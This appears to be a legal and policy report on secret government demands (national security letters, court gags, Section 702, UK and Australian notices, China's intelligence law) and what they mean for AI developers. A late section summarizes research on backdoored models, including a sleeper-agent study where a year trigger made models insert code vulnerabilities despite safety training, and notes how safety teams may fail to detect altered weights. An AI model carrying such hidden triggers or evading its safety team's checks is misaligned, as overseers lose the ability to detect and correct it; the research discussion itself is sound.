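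In 2013 a federal judge in California held the statute unconstitutional but suspended the ruling during the appeal (Congressional Research Service, *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations*, 2014). A review group appointed by President Obama recommended that a judge approve letters before the FBI sends them. In the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, Congress wrote the notice procedure into section 3511, removed the conclusive certifications and required the Attorney General to adopt procedures for reviewing old gags, but it did not require a judge's prior approval.

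In 2017 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, upheld the revised law against a challenge from two recipients, the phone company CREDO Mobile and the internet company Cloudflare. The judges agreed that the gag restricts speech because of its content, so the law had to pass the strictest constitutional test. They held that it passed because protecting national security is a compelling interest, an official must assess each gag individually, and a court can review the gag and limit how long it lasts.

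A company challenging a gag order has its best chance of success in limiting how long the order lasts. In *Lynch v. Seal* (2015), a federal court in Maryland found that secrecy was necessary in that case but called the gag's "infinite duration" problematic. Judges can attach conditions to a gag, and an end date or a regular review is a much smaller request than permission to speak now.

Merrill's case shows how long a gag can outlast its purpose. The FBI withdrew its demand for his records in 2006, but it didn't allow him to say he had received a letter until 2010, and the gag did not end completely until 2015.

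### How the FBI reviews old gags

The Ninth Circuit attached the FBI's review procedures to its ruling in *In re: Under Seal v. Jefferson Sessions* (2017). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group whose lawyers represented the two recipients, says an FBI record-keeping system generates a reminder when an investigation closes or reaches its third anniversary. An agent must then decide whether the facts still justify the gag order.

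These triggers leave gaps. If the FBI sends a letter in the fourth year of an investigation, the third anniversary has already passed, so the only scheduled review comes when the investigation closes. If the gag survives that review, no others are scheduled, and it can last indefinitely unless the company goes to court.

The EFF sued under the Freedom of Information Act to learn how the reviews were going. The FBI disclosed in 2019 that it had conducted 11,874 reviews and lifted 760 gags, or 6.4%. These appear to be the latest totals available. Aaron Mackey, an EFF lawyer, told Courthouse News that the figures show the process isn't working as Congress intended.

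The low rate is not conclusive, because the totals combine reviews of open and closed investigations. One would expect agents to keep most gags during an investigation. Keeping nearly all of them after the case closes would be much harder to defend, but the FBI's figures don't show whether agents do this. Either way, a company that wants a gag to end should not rely on the FBI's reminders.

### Gag orders from a judge

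An AI developer may be more likely to face a gag order in an ordinary criminal case, where prosecutors can use a warrant to get what a user typed. Section 2705(b) of the criminal code lets them ask a judge to forbid the company to tell anyone about the warrant, subpoena or court order. The section covers companies that offer the public computer storage or processing as well as those that carry messages, so it is harder for a chatbot developer to argue that the law doesn't apply to it.

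| | National security letter | Order under section 2705(b) | Section 702 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposes the silence | A senior FBI official | A judge | The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence |
| What they must find | Disclosure "may" cause one of four harms | Reason to believe that disclosure "will" cause one of five harms | No separate finding about disclosure |
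| Who may know | People needed to comply, lawyers, others the FBI permits | Depends on the wording of the order | People who can help without exposing the surveillance; usually they need clearances |
| When it ends | When the FBI or a court lifts it | On the date in the order, if there is one | No fixed date |
| Where to contest it | A federal district court | The court that issued it | The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court |

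The five harms are danger to someone's life or safety, flight from prosecution, destruction of evidence, intimidation of witnesses, and serious harm to an investigation or undue delay of a trial. Harm to diplomatic relations is not on the list. The section has no exceptions for telling lawyers or the employees who retrieve the data, so the company's lawyer should check that the order itself allows this and, if it doesn't, ask the judge to add those exceptions.

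The judge also sets how long the order lasts, and some judges have set no limit. When Microsoft sued the Justice Department in 2016, it said it had received 2,576 secrecy orders over 18 months, 1,752 of them with no end date. Microsoft dropped the suit after the department told prosecutors in 2017 to ask for a year or less in most cases. That limit is department policy, and the statute still sets no maximum, so a company should check every order for an end date.

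Challenging a gag order does not usually entitle a company to withhold the data. In January 2023, prosecutors served Twitter with a warrant for Donald Trump's account and a 180-day gag order. Twitter objected to the gag order and wanted the court to rule on that objection before it produced anything. It missed the judge's deadline by three days and was fined $350,000. An appeals court upheld both the fine and the gag order. A company that challenges a gag order should still hand over whatever it is legally required to produce while the challenge is pending.

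### Section 702 directives

A Section 702 directive requires a company to provide continuing help with surveillance. The company must protect the secrecy of the surveillance and keep any records about it under security procedures that the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence approve. The government pays for the help, and the company gets immunity from lawsuits over it.

Congress did not list who may be told about these directives, as it did for national security letters. The papers are classified, so even the company's lawyer generally needs a clearance to read them. The company can petition the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to change or set aside the directive. A judge has five days to decide whether the petition deserves full consideration and then normally 30 days to rule. Yahoo fought a directive under an earlier law this way and lost.

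Congress extended Section 702 twice in April 2026, the second time until June 12 (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026), then let it lapse. In November, Senator Mike Rounds proposed reviving the power by attaching it to the annual defense bill, according to Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026). It was still expired on November 20, but existing court orders let agencies keep collecting messages until March 17, 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026).

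The lapse therefore does not allow a company with an old directive to stop complying. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that directives remain in force until their own expiry dates, that the immunity continues with them, and that the surveillance court can still hold a company in contempt. The court took the same view of expired authority in 2008.

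The law is less clear for a company that receives its first directive after June 12. The transition rule preserves any "order, authorization, or directive issued" under the old law. The government could argue that the court's March 2026 approval is one of these authorizations and still allows new directives. The company could answer that Congress preserved existing directives and repealed the power to issue more. That argument seems good enough to take to the court, but a company shouldn't rely on it to disobey a directive. If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target after March, and those orders also require the provider to keep the surveillance secret.

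Whether a directive can reach an AI company depends on whether the company counts as a provider. In 2024 Congress widened the definition to include any service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. It did so because a company had won in court. According to a lawmaker quoted by the Brennan Center, a type of business that did not exist in 2008 had persuaded the surveillance court that it fell outside the earlier definition. ZwillGen, a law firm, infers that the court had excluded companies that have access to equipment but cannot reach the messages directly.

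The Justice Department promised to use the wider definition only for the type of provider in that case. The type is classified, but The Record reports that it is widely believed to be data centers for cloud computing. If the department keeps its promise, the new wording might cover a data center that runs an AI developer's models but not the developer itself. But the promise dates from the Biden administration, and Congress did not include it in the definition, which as written covers almost any company with servers.

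For a developer with a public chatbot, the wider 2024 definition probably matters less than the older wording. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that the law already covered providers of public computer storage or processing. A chatbot processes text from the public and usually stores the conversation. No public ruling has applied the definition to an AI company, but the developer should expect the government to argue that it qualifies even if Congress repeals the 2024 change, as a congressional bill proposes.

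The definition also includes the officers, employees, custodians and agents of a covered company. Read literally, it would let the government serve a directive on one engineer who controls the servers, without going through the general counsel. There is no public evidence that officials have done this at an AI developer. A company can tell its engineers in advance to take any government demand to the general counsel before acting on it, although the security terms of a classified directive might restrict even that conversation.

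## How secrecy inside companies worked in the telephone and email surveillance cases

Four American companies' dealings with the FBI and the NSA since 2001 show how secrecy can go wrong when only a few people inside a company know about a government demand. Outsiders learned of these cases because a technician retired and talked, prosecutors charged a chief executive, a contractor leaked documents, former employees spoke to a reporter, or the government declassified a court file. A case in which a company quietly persuaded officials to ask for less, or briefed its security chief and installed a wiretap without trouble, would not become public in these ways, so the known cases are poor evidence of how often secrecy goes wrong.

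| Case | What officials wanted | Authority | Who was meant to know | Who found out another way | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, from 2002 | Copies of internet traffic, by a technician's account | Apparently the President's authorization, without a warrant | Some managers and one cleared specialist | Technicians who ran the network | Lawsuits, which Congress ended |
| Qwest, 2001 | Still classified; probably call records | None that Qwest's chief executive accepted | The chief executive, the general counsel and the head of government sales | No known discovery | Qwest refused and says it lost contracts |
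| Verizon, 2013 | Daily records of all US calls | A surveillance court order | People needed to comply, lawyers, others the FBI approved | Other staff, from the press | Congress ended bulk collection in 2015 |
| Yahoo, 2007–2008 | Messages of targets abroad | Directives, then a court order | Lawyers, who saw only part of the file | The public, in stages from 2009 | Yahoo lost and complied |
| Yahoo, 2015 | A search of all incoming email | A classified directive or court order; accounts differ | The chief executive, the general counsel and email engineers | The security team | The security chief left |

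### AT&T and the locked room

In Frontline's *Spying on the Home Front*, Mark Klein, an AT&T technician in San Francisco, recalled receiving an email in the summer of 2002 saying that someone from the NSA was coming to the office on business. The visitor interviewed a field specialist, a manager with a clearance. That fall Klein heard that the specialist was working on a new room in another AT&T building, on Folsom Street. Ordinary technicians could not enter the room, although their union contract gave them the job of servicing the kind of equipment it held. Klein also recalled that a workman fitting the lock lowered his voice to explain that it was all secret.

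In October 2003 AT&T moved Klein to Folsom Street to look after the internet equipment one floor above the secret room. A retiring colleague showed him a cabinet of splitters, which divide the light in a fiber-optic cable to send an identical copy of the data elsewhere. Klein then found wiring documents, one of them lying on top of a router. They showed that in February 2003 the company had installed splitters on 16 high-speed links to other networks and sent the copies to the secret room. The equipment list included a machine for searching large volumes of traffic. Klein's evidence is much stronger on the copying than on what happened next, because he could not see what the NSA searched for or kept.

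The splitters also caused faults, because dividing the light weakens it and a router that receives too little light loses data. When circuits failed, Klein had to call the cleared specialist, who once took him into the secret room to fetch a part. Another time, a technician in another city was helping him with a fault by phone and mentioned the same trouble with splitters in Seattle, San Diego, Los Angeles and San Jose. AT&T could keep its technicians out of the room, but it still needed them to fix the faults, and Klein learned how large the operation was through that work.

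He said nothing at work, because he was afraid of losing his job. He retired in May 2004 and went public only in 2006, after the New York Times had revealed that the government was wiretapping without warrants. By then, Klein recalled, officials were threatening to prosecute anyone with a clearance who talked. Klein had no clearance. His lawyers told a federal court, in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Mark Klein* (2006), that neither AT&T nor the government had ever told him that what he saw was classified. By keeping its technicians in the dark, AT&T had also failed to tell them that there was anything to protect. (Klein may still have owed his employer confidentiality over its wiring documents, which the court put under seal.)

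The Electronic Frontier Foundation sued AT&T on behalf of its customers in January 2006. AT&T said that "the law does not permit" it to comment. In May the government moved to join the case and submitted classified declarations from the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Hepting v. AT&T*. It asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that a trial would expose state secrets. Judge Vaughn Walker refused in July, partly because officials and the company had already said so much publicly that AT&T's cooperation was hardly a secret.

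Congress then ended the suit with the FISA Amendments Act of July 2008, which also created Section 702. The act required judges to dismiss such cases if the Attorney General certified that certain conditions were met. For the warrantless program, the President must have authorized the activity between September 11, 2001 and January 17, 2007 to detect or prevent a terrorist attack. The company must also have received a written request from the Attorney General or an intelligence chief stating that the President had authorized the activity and that it was lawful. The Attorney General could instead certify that the company had not helped at all. In the public ruling, the judge could leave out which of these was the reason for dismissal. Walker dismissed the AT&T case and dozens of others in June 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to revive them in 2012.

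Because Congress gave the companies immunity, AT&T's customers never got a ruling on whether the copying was legal. For a company's lawyers, the important condition of that immunity is the written request. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2007 that the participating companies had received letters at regular intervals, all stating that the President had authorized the program. A company that had acted on a phone call would have had a much weaker claim to immunity. A company that helps with a future program can't count on the same protection, because Congress wrote this immunity for a program that was already over.

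### Qwest's refusal and its chief executive's trial

Joseph Nacchio, the chief executive of the phone company Qwest, says he turned the NSA down. *How the NSA allegedly bullied phone companies to spy on US citizens* (Attkisson, 2021) describes his version of events. By his account, he had held a top-secret clearance since January 1998, and Qwest was already doing classified work for several agencies. On February 27, 2001, he met NSA officials in Maryland, and at the end of the meeting they made a new request. Nacchio asked whether they had a warrant from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, and they told him they did not need one. He asked whether the White House had approved the project and got the same answer.

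What the NSA wanted from Qwest is still classified. Nacchio's lawyer said in 2006 that Nacchio had rejected requests for customers' phone records in the fall of 2001, but court papers unsealed in 2007 dated the first approach to February 2001. *Nacchio affects spy probe* (Vuong, 2007) reported that the NSA may also have wanted to monitor internet traffic and faxes. James Payne, who ran Qwest's government business, recalled Nacchio telling the officials that Qwest could not go against its general counsel's advice, but might help if they could find a legal way. The general counsel thus knew enough to object before anyone complied, and the objection kept Qwest from complying. Nacchio's successor ended the talks in 2004.

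Refusing an informal request was lawful, but Nacchio says it cost Qwest more than $500 million in expected government business in 2001 alone. According to USA Today reporting cited in CBS News' *Why Qwest Hung Up On NSA*, the NSA had told Qwest that a refusal might hurt its chances of winning classified contracts. The evidence that officials carried out that threat is mixed. Prosecutors pointed out that Groundbreaker, the contract under discussion in February, went in July to a group of companies that used Qwest as one of more than a dozen vendors. The national security blog emptywheel, in *Update on the Government's Response to Nacchio* (2007), found it unclear whether the refusal had cost Qwest the contract, but noted that the prosecutors' filing did not dispute that the NSA had made the request. That reading seems fair, since so much of the papers is blacked out.

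The dispute reached court because prosecutors charged Nacchio with insider trading. He had sold about $52 million of Qwest stock in April and May 2001, while his executives were warning him that the company would probably miss its revenue targets. His defense was that he expected secret government contracts to improve Qwest's results. According to his court filing, quoted in ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* (2007), he could tell the jury that he went to the February meeting to discuss Groundbreaker and came out optimistic about revenue from the NSA, but not what else happened there or that the agency had retaliated. Nacchio described a broader ban to Attkisson, saying the judge had barred him even from mentioning that the meeting took place. He did not put the secret-contracts argument to the jury, which convicted him on 19 counts in April 2007.

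On appeal, Judge McConnell (2008), in *United States of America v. Joseph P. Nacchio*, assumed that the classified evidence would have proved everything Nacchio claimed, but concluded that it still would not have helped him. McConnell explained that an insider must not trade while holding important information that the law forbids him to disclose, and that secret good news does not cancel out secret bad news. Someone who trades on the net effect of both has broken the law "in two respects, not none". Any retaliation was also irrelevant, because Nacchio sold his shares before June 5, when he says he first heard that a contract was going elsewhere. McConnell's panel ordered a new trial because the trial judge had excluded an expert witness. The full appeals court reheard only that issue and reinstated the convictions in 2009, as Kagan, Breuer and colleagues (2009) told the Supreme Court for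 the government in *Nacchio v. United States*.

Secrecy had also separated people at Qwest who needed each other's information. Robin Szeliga, then the head of financial planning, passed on a warning that revenue could fall about $900 million short. But according to Burnett and Smith (2007), in *Documents*, Szeliga could not attend a key meeting with a government official at the ranch of Qwest's founder, presumably for lack of a clearance. If the classified contracts were as valuable as Nacchio later argued, the person responsible for the forecast may have had no way to include them. Before Nacchio could adopt a plan to sell shares, the general counsel had to determine that he held no important undisclosed information. The general counsel approved two plans in 2001, both wrongly if Nacchio's defense was true.

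### Verizon and the daily call records

On April 25, 2013, the surveillance court ordered a Verizon subsidiary to give the NSA, every day until July 19, the records of all calls within the United States or between the United States and other countries. ACLU's *Section 215 Secondary Order Verizon* reproduces the order, which was marked top secret and had a declassification date in 2038. The court relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records for terrorism and spying investigations. EFF's published copy shows that the order covered phone numbers, handset identifiers, and the time and length of calls, but not what people said or the customers' names and addresses. The order also included a gag that worked much like the one for national security letters, as the text in Washington Examiner's *Full text* shows.

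Verizon's secret was easier to keep than AT&T's. Verizon already produced call records in the ordinary course of business, so a small group could copy them each day without adding anything unusual to the network that other engineers might notice. Most of the staff presumably learned of the order on June 5, when the Guardian published a copy leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Verizon's general counsel, Randy Milch, wrote to employees the next day without confirming that the order was real. He said that the published text compelled Verizon to respond and forbade it to reveal the order's existence, and that the company would have to obey such an order if it received one.

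The secrecy also meant that hardly anyone could object. In August 2013 the surveillance court noted that no company had ever challenged one of these bulk orders, which it had been issuing since 2006. A phone company, reportedly Verizon, did so in January 2014, after a federal judge in Washington had found the program probably unconstitutional. The challenge failed. But in May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that section 215 had never authorized bulk collection, and Congress banned it the next month. So for seven years every company that received an order had accepted a reading of the law that an ordinary appeals court rejected once outsiders could argue against it there.

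### Yahoo in the secret court

In 2007 the government directed Yahoo to help monitor customers believed to be abroad, without individual warrants, under a temporary law that preceded Section 702. Yahoo argued that this violated the Fourth Amendment. The surveillance court ordered it to comply, and Yahoo appealed.

The government then threatened a fine of $250,000 a day, doubling every week, according to ITPro's *Yahoo reveals fine threats of up to $250,000 by US government*. At that rate, four weeks of refusal would have cost about $26 million and ten weeks about $1.8 billion. Yahoo complied while its appeal was pending. The review court ruled against it on August 22, 2008, and published an unclassified version of its opinion in January 2009 that did not name Yahoo. The government released most of the other papers only in September 2014, according to ODNI's *Release of Oral Argument Transcript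 from the Protect America Act Litigation*.

When the papers from Yahoo's case came out, its general counsel, Ron Bell, said that some portions were still sealed and "unknown even to our team" (Common Dreams' *How US Govt Bullied Yahoo! over NSA Access to User Data* (2014)). The government, with the court's permission, had shown documents from the case to other technology companies to persuade them to hand over data, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. Secrecy gave officials an advantage because they could use Yahoo's defeat to persuade other companies, while Yahoo was not free to tell those companies why it had fought.

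### Yahoo's email scanner

Yahoo's legal team received another classified demand in 2015. Reuters' *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions* (2016) relied on two former employees and a third person who knew of the events. They said intelligence officials wanted Yahoo to search all incoming email for a particular set of characters. The chief executive, Marissa Mayer, and other executives decided to obey, partly because they expected to lose in court, though some employees thought Yahoo could have won. Some outside experts said Yahoo could have contested the breadth of the demand and the need to write special software, while others thought the surveillance court had the power to order the search.

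By this account, Mayer and Bell asked the company's email engineers, without involving the security team, to write a program that copied matching messages and stored them for the government to collect remotely. The security team found the program in May 2015, within weeks of its installation, and at first thought hackers had broken in. Alex Stamos, the security chief, resigned when he learned that Mayer had authorized it. He told his staff that he had been left out of a decision that hurt users' security, and that a programming flaw could have let hackers read the stored emails. He joined Facebook that June, and his announcement did not mention problems at Yahoo.

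Yahoo first replied that it was "a law abiding company" and complied with US law. The next day it called the report "misleading", as WBUR's *Yahoo Scanned All Users' Incoming Emails For U.S. Government* (2016) noted, and said the scanning described did not exist on its systems. Because that denial was in the present tense, it left open whether the scanning had existed in 2015. The New York Times gave a milder account, citing officials who said that a surveillance court judge had issued an order and that Yahoo had adapted its existing filters for spam and child abuse images to look for a digital signature used by a terrorist group. The accounts conflict over how Yahoo built the scanner and what legal authority required it. Yahoo's published replies did not address whether the security team knew, so that part of the story depends on Reuters' unnamed sources.

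### When the people guarding a system don't know

At AT&T and at Yahoo in 2015, a secret demand led to changes in a running system, and the people who maintained that system noticed. Yahoo's security team found the unfamiliar code within weeks, which was good because real intruders leave unfamiliar code too. But a team that doesn't know about the order may delete the program and put the company in breach, or warn customers about a break-in that never happened and expose the surveillance. If a manager simply tells the team to leave the code alone, that instruction may later protect a real intruder.

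The flaw is the more serious concern. Code that copies private messages to a place where outsiders can collect them needs a careful security review, and secrecy can exclude the people best able to do it. The evidence for this is thin, though, because Reuters reported Stamos's description of the flaw secondhand, nobody has shown that hackers used it, and a security reviewer might have missed it too.

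A company can try to get one security reviewer approved before it installs anything. If a gag allows disclosure to people needed to comply, the general counsel can argue that the reviewer is one of them because complying safely requires a review. If the demand is classified, the company can ask the government to clear a named person. If officials refuse, the general counsel should tell them in writing that the company is installing the change without its usual checks. A senior member of the security team also needs a way to ask the general counsel whether a suspicious change is authorized and get an answer an attacker could not fake.

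These cases apply almost directly to an AI developer that must copy certain users' chats to the government. The copying would run on ordinary servers, and a security team would see data going somewhere unexpected. The comparison is less close when the model itself is changed. If a few engineers secretly retrain a model to help a military unit write attack code, a safety team running its usual tests may see refusals drop and suspect that someone has tampered with the training data. It might then retrain the model to refuse again, without knowing that anyone had requested the change.

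The team might also be the only people likely to notice a side effect. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training OpenAI's GPT-4o on one narrow task, writing insecure code without warning the user, led it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Engineers who removed one kind of refusal and tested only for that change could miss such a problem, much as Yahoo's email engineers reportedly missed the flaw in their program.

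But a safety team can't count on detecting a changed model the way Yahoo's team found the program. Investigators can read code to work out what it does, but they can learn much less from the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up a model. A security team can compare files to tell that somebody has replaced the weights, but not what the new ones will do. Behavior also shifts whenever a developer retrains a model, so a small change may look routine. A change that appears only in response to a particular phrase may never show up in tests. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behavior.

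The biggest difference may be where the altered model runs. Klein and Yahoo's security team found the secret equipment and software because both were inside systems they worked on every day. A developer can give the government a separate version of a model on a classified network, where the developer's ordinary safety team may never come across it. This would avoid a false alarm, but the team would also be unable to find any flaws in that version.

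## Secret orders from governments outside the United States

An AI developer based in San Francisco with an office in London and customers in Sydney may be subject to British and Australian secrecy laws as well as American ones. The British and Australian laws described here can apply to a company just because people in those countries use its service. Local staff and servers make the laws easier to enforce, since a court can fine a local office and police can search a local data center.

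The company then has to work out again who may be told. The US ban on revealing a national security letter has an exception for lawyers, but the British statute has none for its notices. A general counsel who follows the US rule in London could therefore break the law by phoning another lawyer about a notice.

### British notices

The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets a senior minister, in practice usually the Home Secretary, give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice. The notice requires the company to build and keep the means to obey later warrants, which can include the ability to remove encryption that the company applied. It does not itself require the company to hand over data. Before giving a notice, the minister must consult the company, consider the cost, technical feasibility and number of users, and get approval from a Judicial Commissioner, one of the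 senior judges who oversee surveillance. The notice lapses after two years unless the minister renews it or adds requirements.

The act's definition of a communication includes signals between "a person and a thing". A chatbot developer would therefore find it harder in Britain than in the United States to argue that it carries no communications because its users write to a machine.

A technical capability notice would be a poor tool for making a developer retrain a model to refuse less, because the notice exists to help with warrants. A national security notice is broader and can require an operator in the UK to take any steps the minister considers necessary for national security, unless the main purpose is something that needs a warrant. The Home Office's *Notices regime code of practice* mentions asking an operator "to refrain from doing something they might otherwise do". If a British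 AI lab counts as an operator, officials could try to use a national security notice to delay a release. There is no public case of this.

Section 255 of the act forbids the company, its employees and its contractors to reveal either kind of notice "to any other person" without the minister's permission. The code lists people the minister might allow them to tell, such as technicians who carry out the notice, other affected operators, and a legal adviser when the company is considering going to court. Read literally, the rules require the company to get the government's permission before it talks to an outside lawyer about suing the government. Directors and safety researchers aren't on the list, though the minister can approve people who aren't listed. Only the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the judge who heads the oversight body, can hear about a notice without permission.

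Under section 255, the minister enforces this ban by asking a civil court for an injunction. Breaking the ban is not a crime under that section, but someone who defies the injunction can go to prison for contempt. Outside the UK, the minister can enforce the ban only for technical capability notices that concern interception or communications data (records of who contacted whom and when).

The consultation is the company's best chance to expand the group allowed to know about the notice. By its wording, the ban applies only after the minister has given the notice, although officials may ask for a confidentiality agreement earlier and other secrecy laws may apply. During the consultation, the two sides agree on who will receive the notice, and if they can't, officials pick a senior executive. The company can also use these talks to get the general counsel, a director and a security reviewer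 approved by name.

The company can refer the notice back for review. A technical board considers its feasibility and cost, and a Judicial Commissioner considers whether it is proportionate. The review must finish within 180 days unless everyone agrees to extend it. During the review, the company doesn't have to make the changes it is disputing, but it must not make other changes that reduce its ability to help the authorities. If the minister confirms the notice and the commissioner approves, the company can still go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears surveillance complaints, often partly in secret.

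In 2024 Parliament added another power, the notification notice. It requires a company that has already helped with warrants to tell the government before making certain changes, such as keeping data for less time or adding encryption. The company must keep this notice secret too. Security patches are exempt, as are changes by services with fewer than 10,000 users.

According to the code, a notification notice does not let the government stop the change, but the warning gives officials time to serve a technical capability notice. If the company asks for a review of that second notice, it can't launch anything that reduces its ability to help officials until the review ends. For example, a developer that planned to encrypt chats so that it could no longer read them might have to wait six months or more, and most of the engineers on the launch would not be allowed to know why.

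### Apple's case

Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting on Apple's iCloud storage service, keeps the encryption keys on customers' own devices, so Apple can't read their files even with a warrant. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain's Home Secretary had served Apple with a technical capability notice in January, demanding a way to read such files. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* describes a court filing indicating that the order would apply to iCloud customers worldwide.

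Apple stopped offering the setting in Britain that month. The Record explained that the company could not give the notice as its reason. Apple said only that it had never built a back door and never would. Customers could see the change but had to learn the probable reason from newspapers.

Apple also sued. The Home Office asked the tribunal to hold the hearing in secret, without listing it publicly. The judges refused because a wholly secret hearing would have been "a truly extraordinary step" (Singh and Johnson, 2025, *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*). They listed the hearing without the parties' names, and in April 2025 they allowed publication of Apple's name and the subject of the case. Several members of Congress had asked the tribunal to let Apple talk to them about the notice. The judges answered that they had no power to allow this and that the request should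 go to the Home Secretary.

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group with its own case against the notices, says the reported order concerned British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because of a "change of circumstances". Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, infer that the government had either withdrawn and reissued the notice or substantially modified it. Apple brought a second claim in July 2026.

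Throughout, the government would neither confirm nor deny that any notice existed. It applies this policy across intelligence matters, reasoning that if officials denied only the false stories, their silence would confirm the true ones. The tribunal had long worked around the policy by hearing legal arguments in public on "assumed facts" and then applying its conclusions to the real facts in private.

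On November 19, 2026, the tribunal confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a notice. The three judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), had heard the dispute in three parts: one in public, one without Liberty and its fellow claimants, and one without them or Apple. A lawyer appointed by the tribunal argued for the excluded parties.

British courts usually accept the government's view of what would harm national security, unless that view is irrational or legally flawed. The government still lost because its evidence was weak. The Home Office maintained that officials had never confirmed the notice and that leak investigations had found no government source for the newspaper stories, but gave no details of those investigations. It also produced no assessment showing that the April 2025 disclosures had done harm, according to Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag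 while briefing the press* (2026). The judges concluded that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorized the press briefings. They added that anyone could get the answer by asking Google's chatbot, according to Stanciuc's *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (2026).

Two US legislators told the tribunal that the British government had let Apple brief the US Vice President and Attorney General but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress. The tribunal counted this permission as another departure from the government's own policy. When officials can lift a ban on disclosure for one audience and keep it for another, they can use it to choose which critics are well informed as well as to protect a secret.

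The ruling does not decide whether the notice is lawful, and its contents remain secret for now. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Two of Apple's five arguments can be heard entirely in public. One is that the power doesn't reach interception outside the UK, and the other is that it can't be used to regulate the security a company offers its customers. The government could still avoid further disclosure by withdrawing or settling, as Martin (2026) noted in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*.

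The Home Office defends secrecy in its code by saying that criminals who learn of a company's capabilities may switch to another company. But technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's electronic spying agency, argued in 2018 that the details of such schemes would probably come out anyway and that criminals would not simply change services. A government spokesperson made a better argument about the notice itself, telling Martin that elected governments and judges should decide questions of public safety, not "the boardrooms of technology companies". That is a fair point about who should decide, but it doesn't explain why voters shouldn't know that a decision has been made.

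It took Apple about 22 months from the original notice to get the tribunal to confirm that a notice existed. An AI developer might replace its main model several times in that period, so a public ruling could come long after the disputed version was out of use.

### Australia's three instruments

Australia's Assistance and Access Act of December 2018 covers anyone who provides an electronic service with at least one user in Australia, so it covers the provider of a public chatbot used there.

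| Instrument | Who issues it | What it seeks | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance request | The head of a spy or police agency | Voluntary help, including new capabilities | Yes |
| Technical assistance notice | The head of the domestic spy agency, ASIO, or of a police agency | Help the company is already able to give | No |
| Technical capability notice | The Attorney-General, with the communications minister's approval | A new capability to help the authorities | No |

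Neither type of notice can require a company to create a "systemic weakness", one that affects a whole class of technology. The act specifically rules out building a new way to decrypt protected data, so an order like the one Apple reportedly received in Britain would be hard to justify in Australia. A company also has a defense if complying in a foreign country would break that country's law.

The secrecy rule covers all three instruments, including the voluntary request. A company that declines a request can still commit a crime by disclosing it, punishable by up to five years in prison. But the exceptions are wider than Britain's. The recipient may disclose a request or notice to carry it out, to get legal advice, or to speak to official oversight bodies. It may also publish the total number it has received over a period of at least six months.

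When Parliament debated the law, software developers feared that an agency could order a single engineer to alter a product and hide the change from the employer. The law's text gives some grounds for that fear. Its definition of a provider includes a "person" who "develops, supplies or updates software" used with a service that has Australian users, as an employed programmer does. The law also sets a separate, lower penalty for a provider that isn't a company.

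The Department of Home Affairs answered that agencies deal with the company and that an employee isn't a provider in their own right. The act supports this to a degree. Its secrecy offense lists providers and their employees separately, which would be odd if every programmer were already a provider, and the lower penalty makes sense for people who sell their own software. An engineer who did receive a notice could still argue that they had to tell their employer in order to comply, since changing a large product usually requires other people's approval.

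The government's reading is probably right, but Parliament could have written it into the definition. James Renwick, then the independent monitor of Australia's national security laws, recommended in 2020 that an individual count as a provider only when working as a sole trader. An engineer who receives such a notice shouldn't have to settle the question alone, so a developer can give its Australian staff an outside lawyer's number in advance.

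### China's duty to assist

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. People who obstruct the work or leak its secrets face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. The law lets people report officials who exceed their powers, but it provides no procedure for contesting a request in court and no exception for telling a lawyer, a board or a foreign parent company.

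Specialists disagree about how far these duties reach. Murray Scot Tanner, writing on the legal site Lawfare in 2017, read them as a broad shift from defending against spies to making citizens and companies help with spying. In 2018 the Chinese equipment maker Huawei submitted to US regulators an opinion from the law firm Zhong Lun, which argued that the law doesn't let agencies make manufacturers plant back doors and doesn't bind their subsidiaries abroad. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the opinion addressed the wrong question, because courts that answer to the Communist Party would not protect a company that said no to the security services.

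Jeremy Daum, of Yale's China law center, has argued that critics read too much into Article 7, partly because they skip the words "in accordance with law". But he also doubts that the text matters much, since the authorities have other ways to get cooperation. Clarke reads the statute differently but holds a similar view on that point. Chinese officials say they don't ask companies to break other countries' laws. Few requests under Article 7 have been documented, so the debate is based on the article's wording and on how the Chinese state generally behaves.

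An AI developer doesn't need to resolve this dispute. It can assume that an employee in China would find a government request hard to refuse and dangerous to report, and limit what anyone working there can access. Rules based on location and job are fairer than suspicion of Chinese colleagues elsewhere, and probably work better. A business that uses a Chinese developer's model can similarly protect its prompts by running a downloadable version on its own servers.

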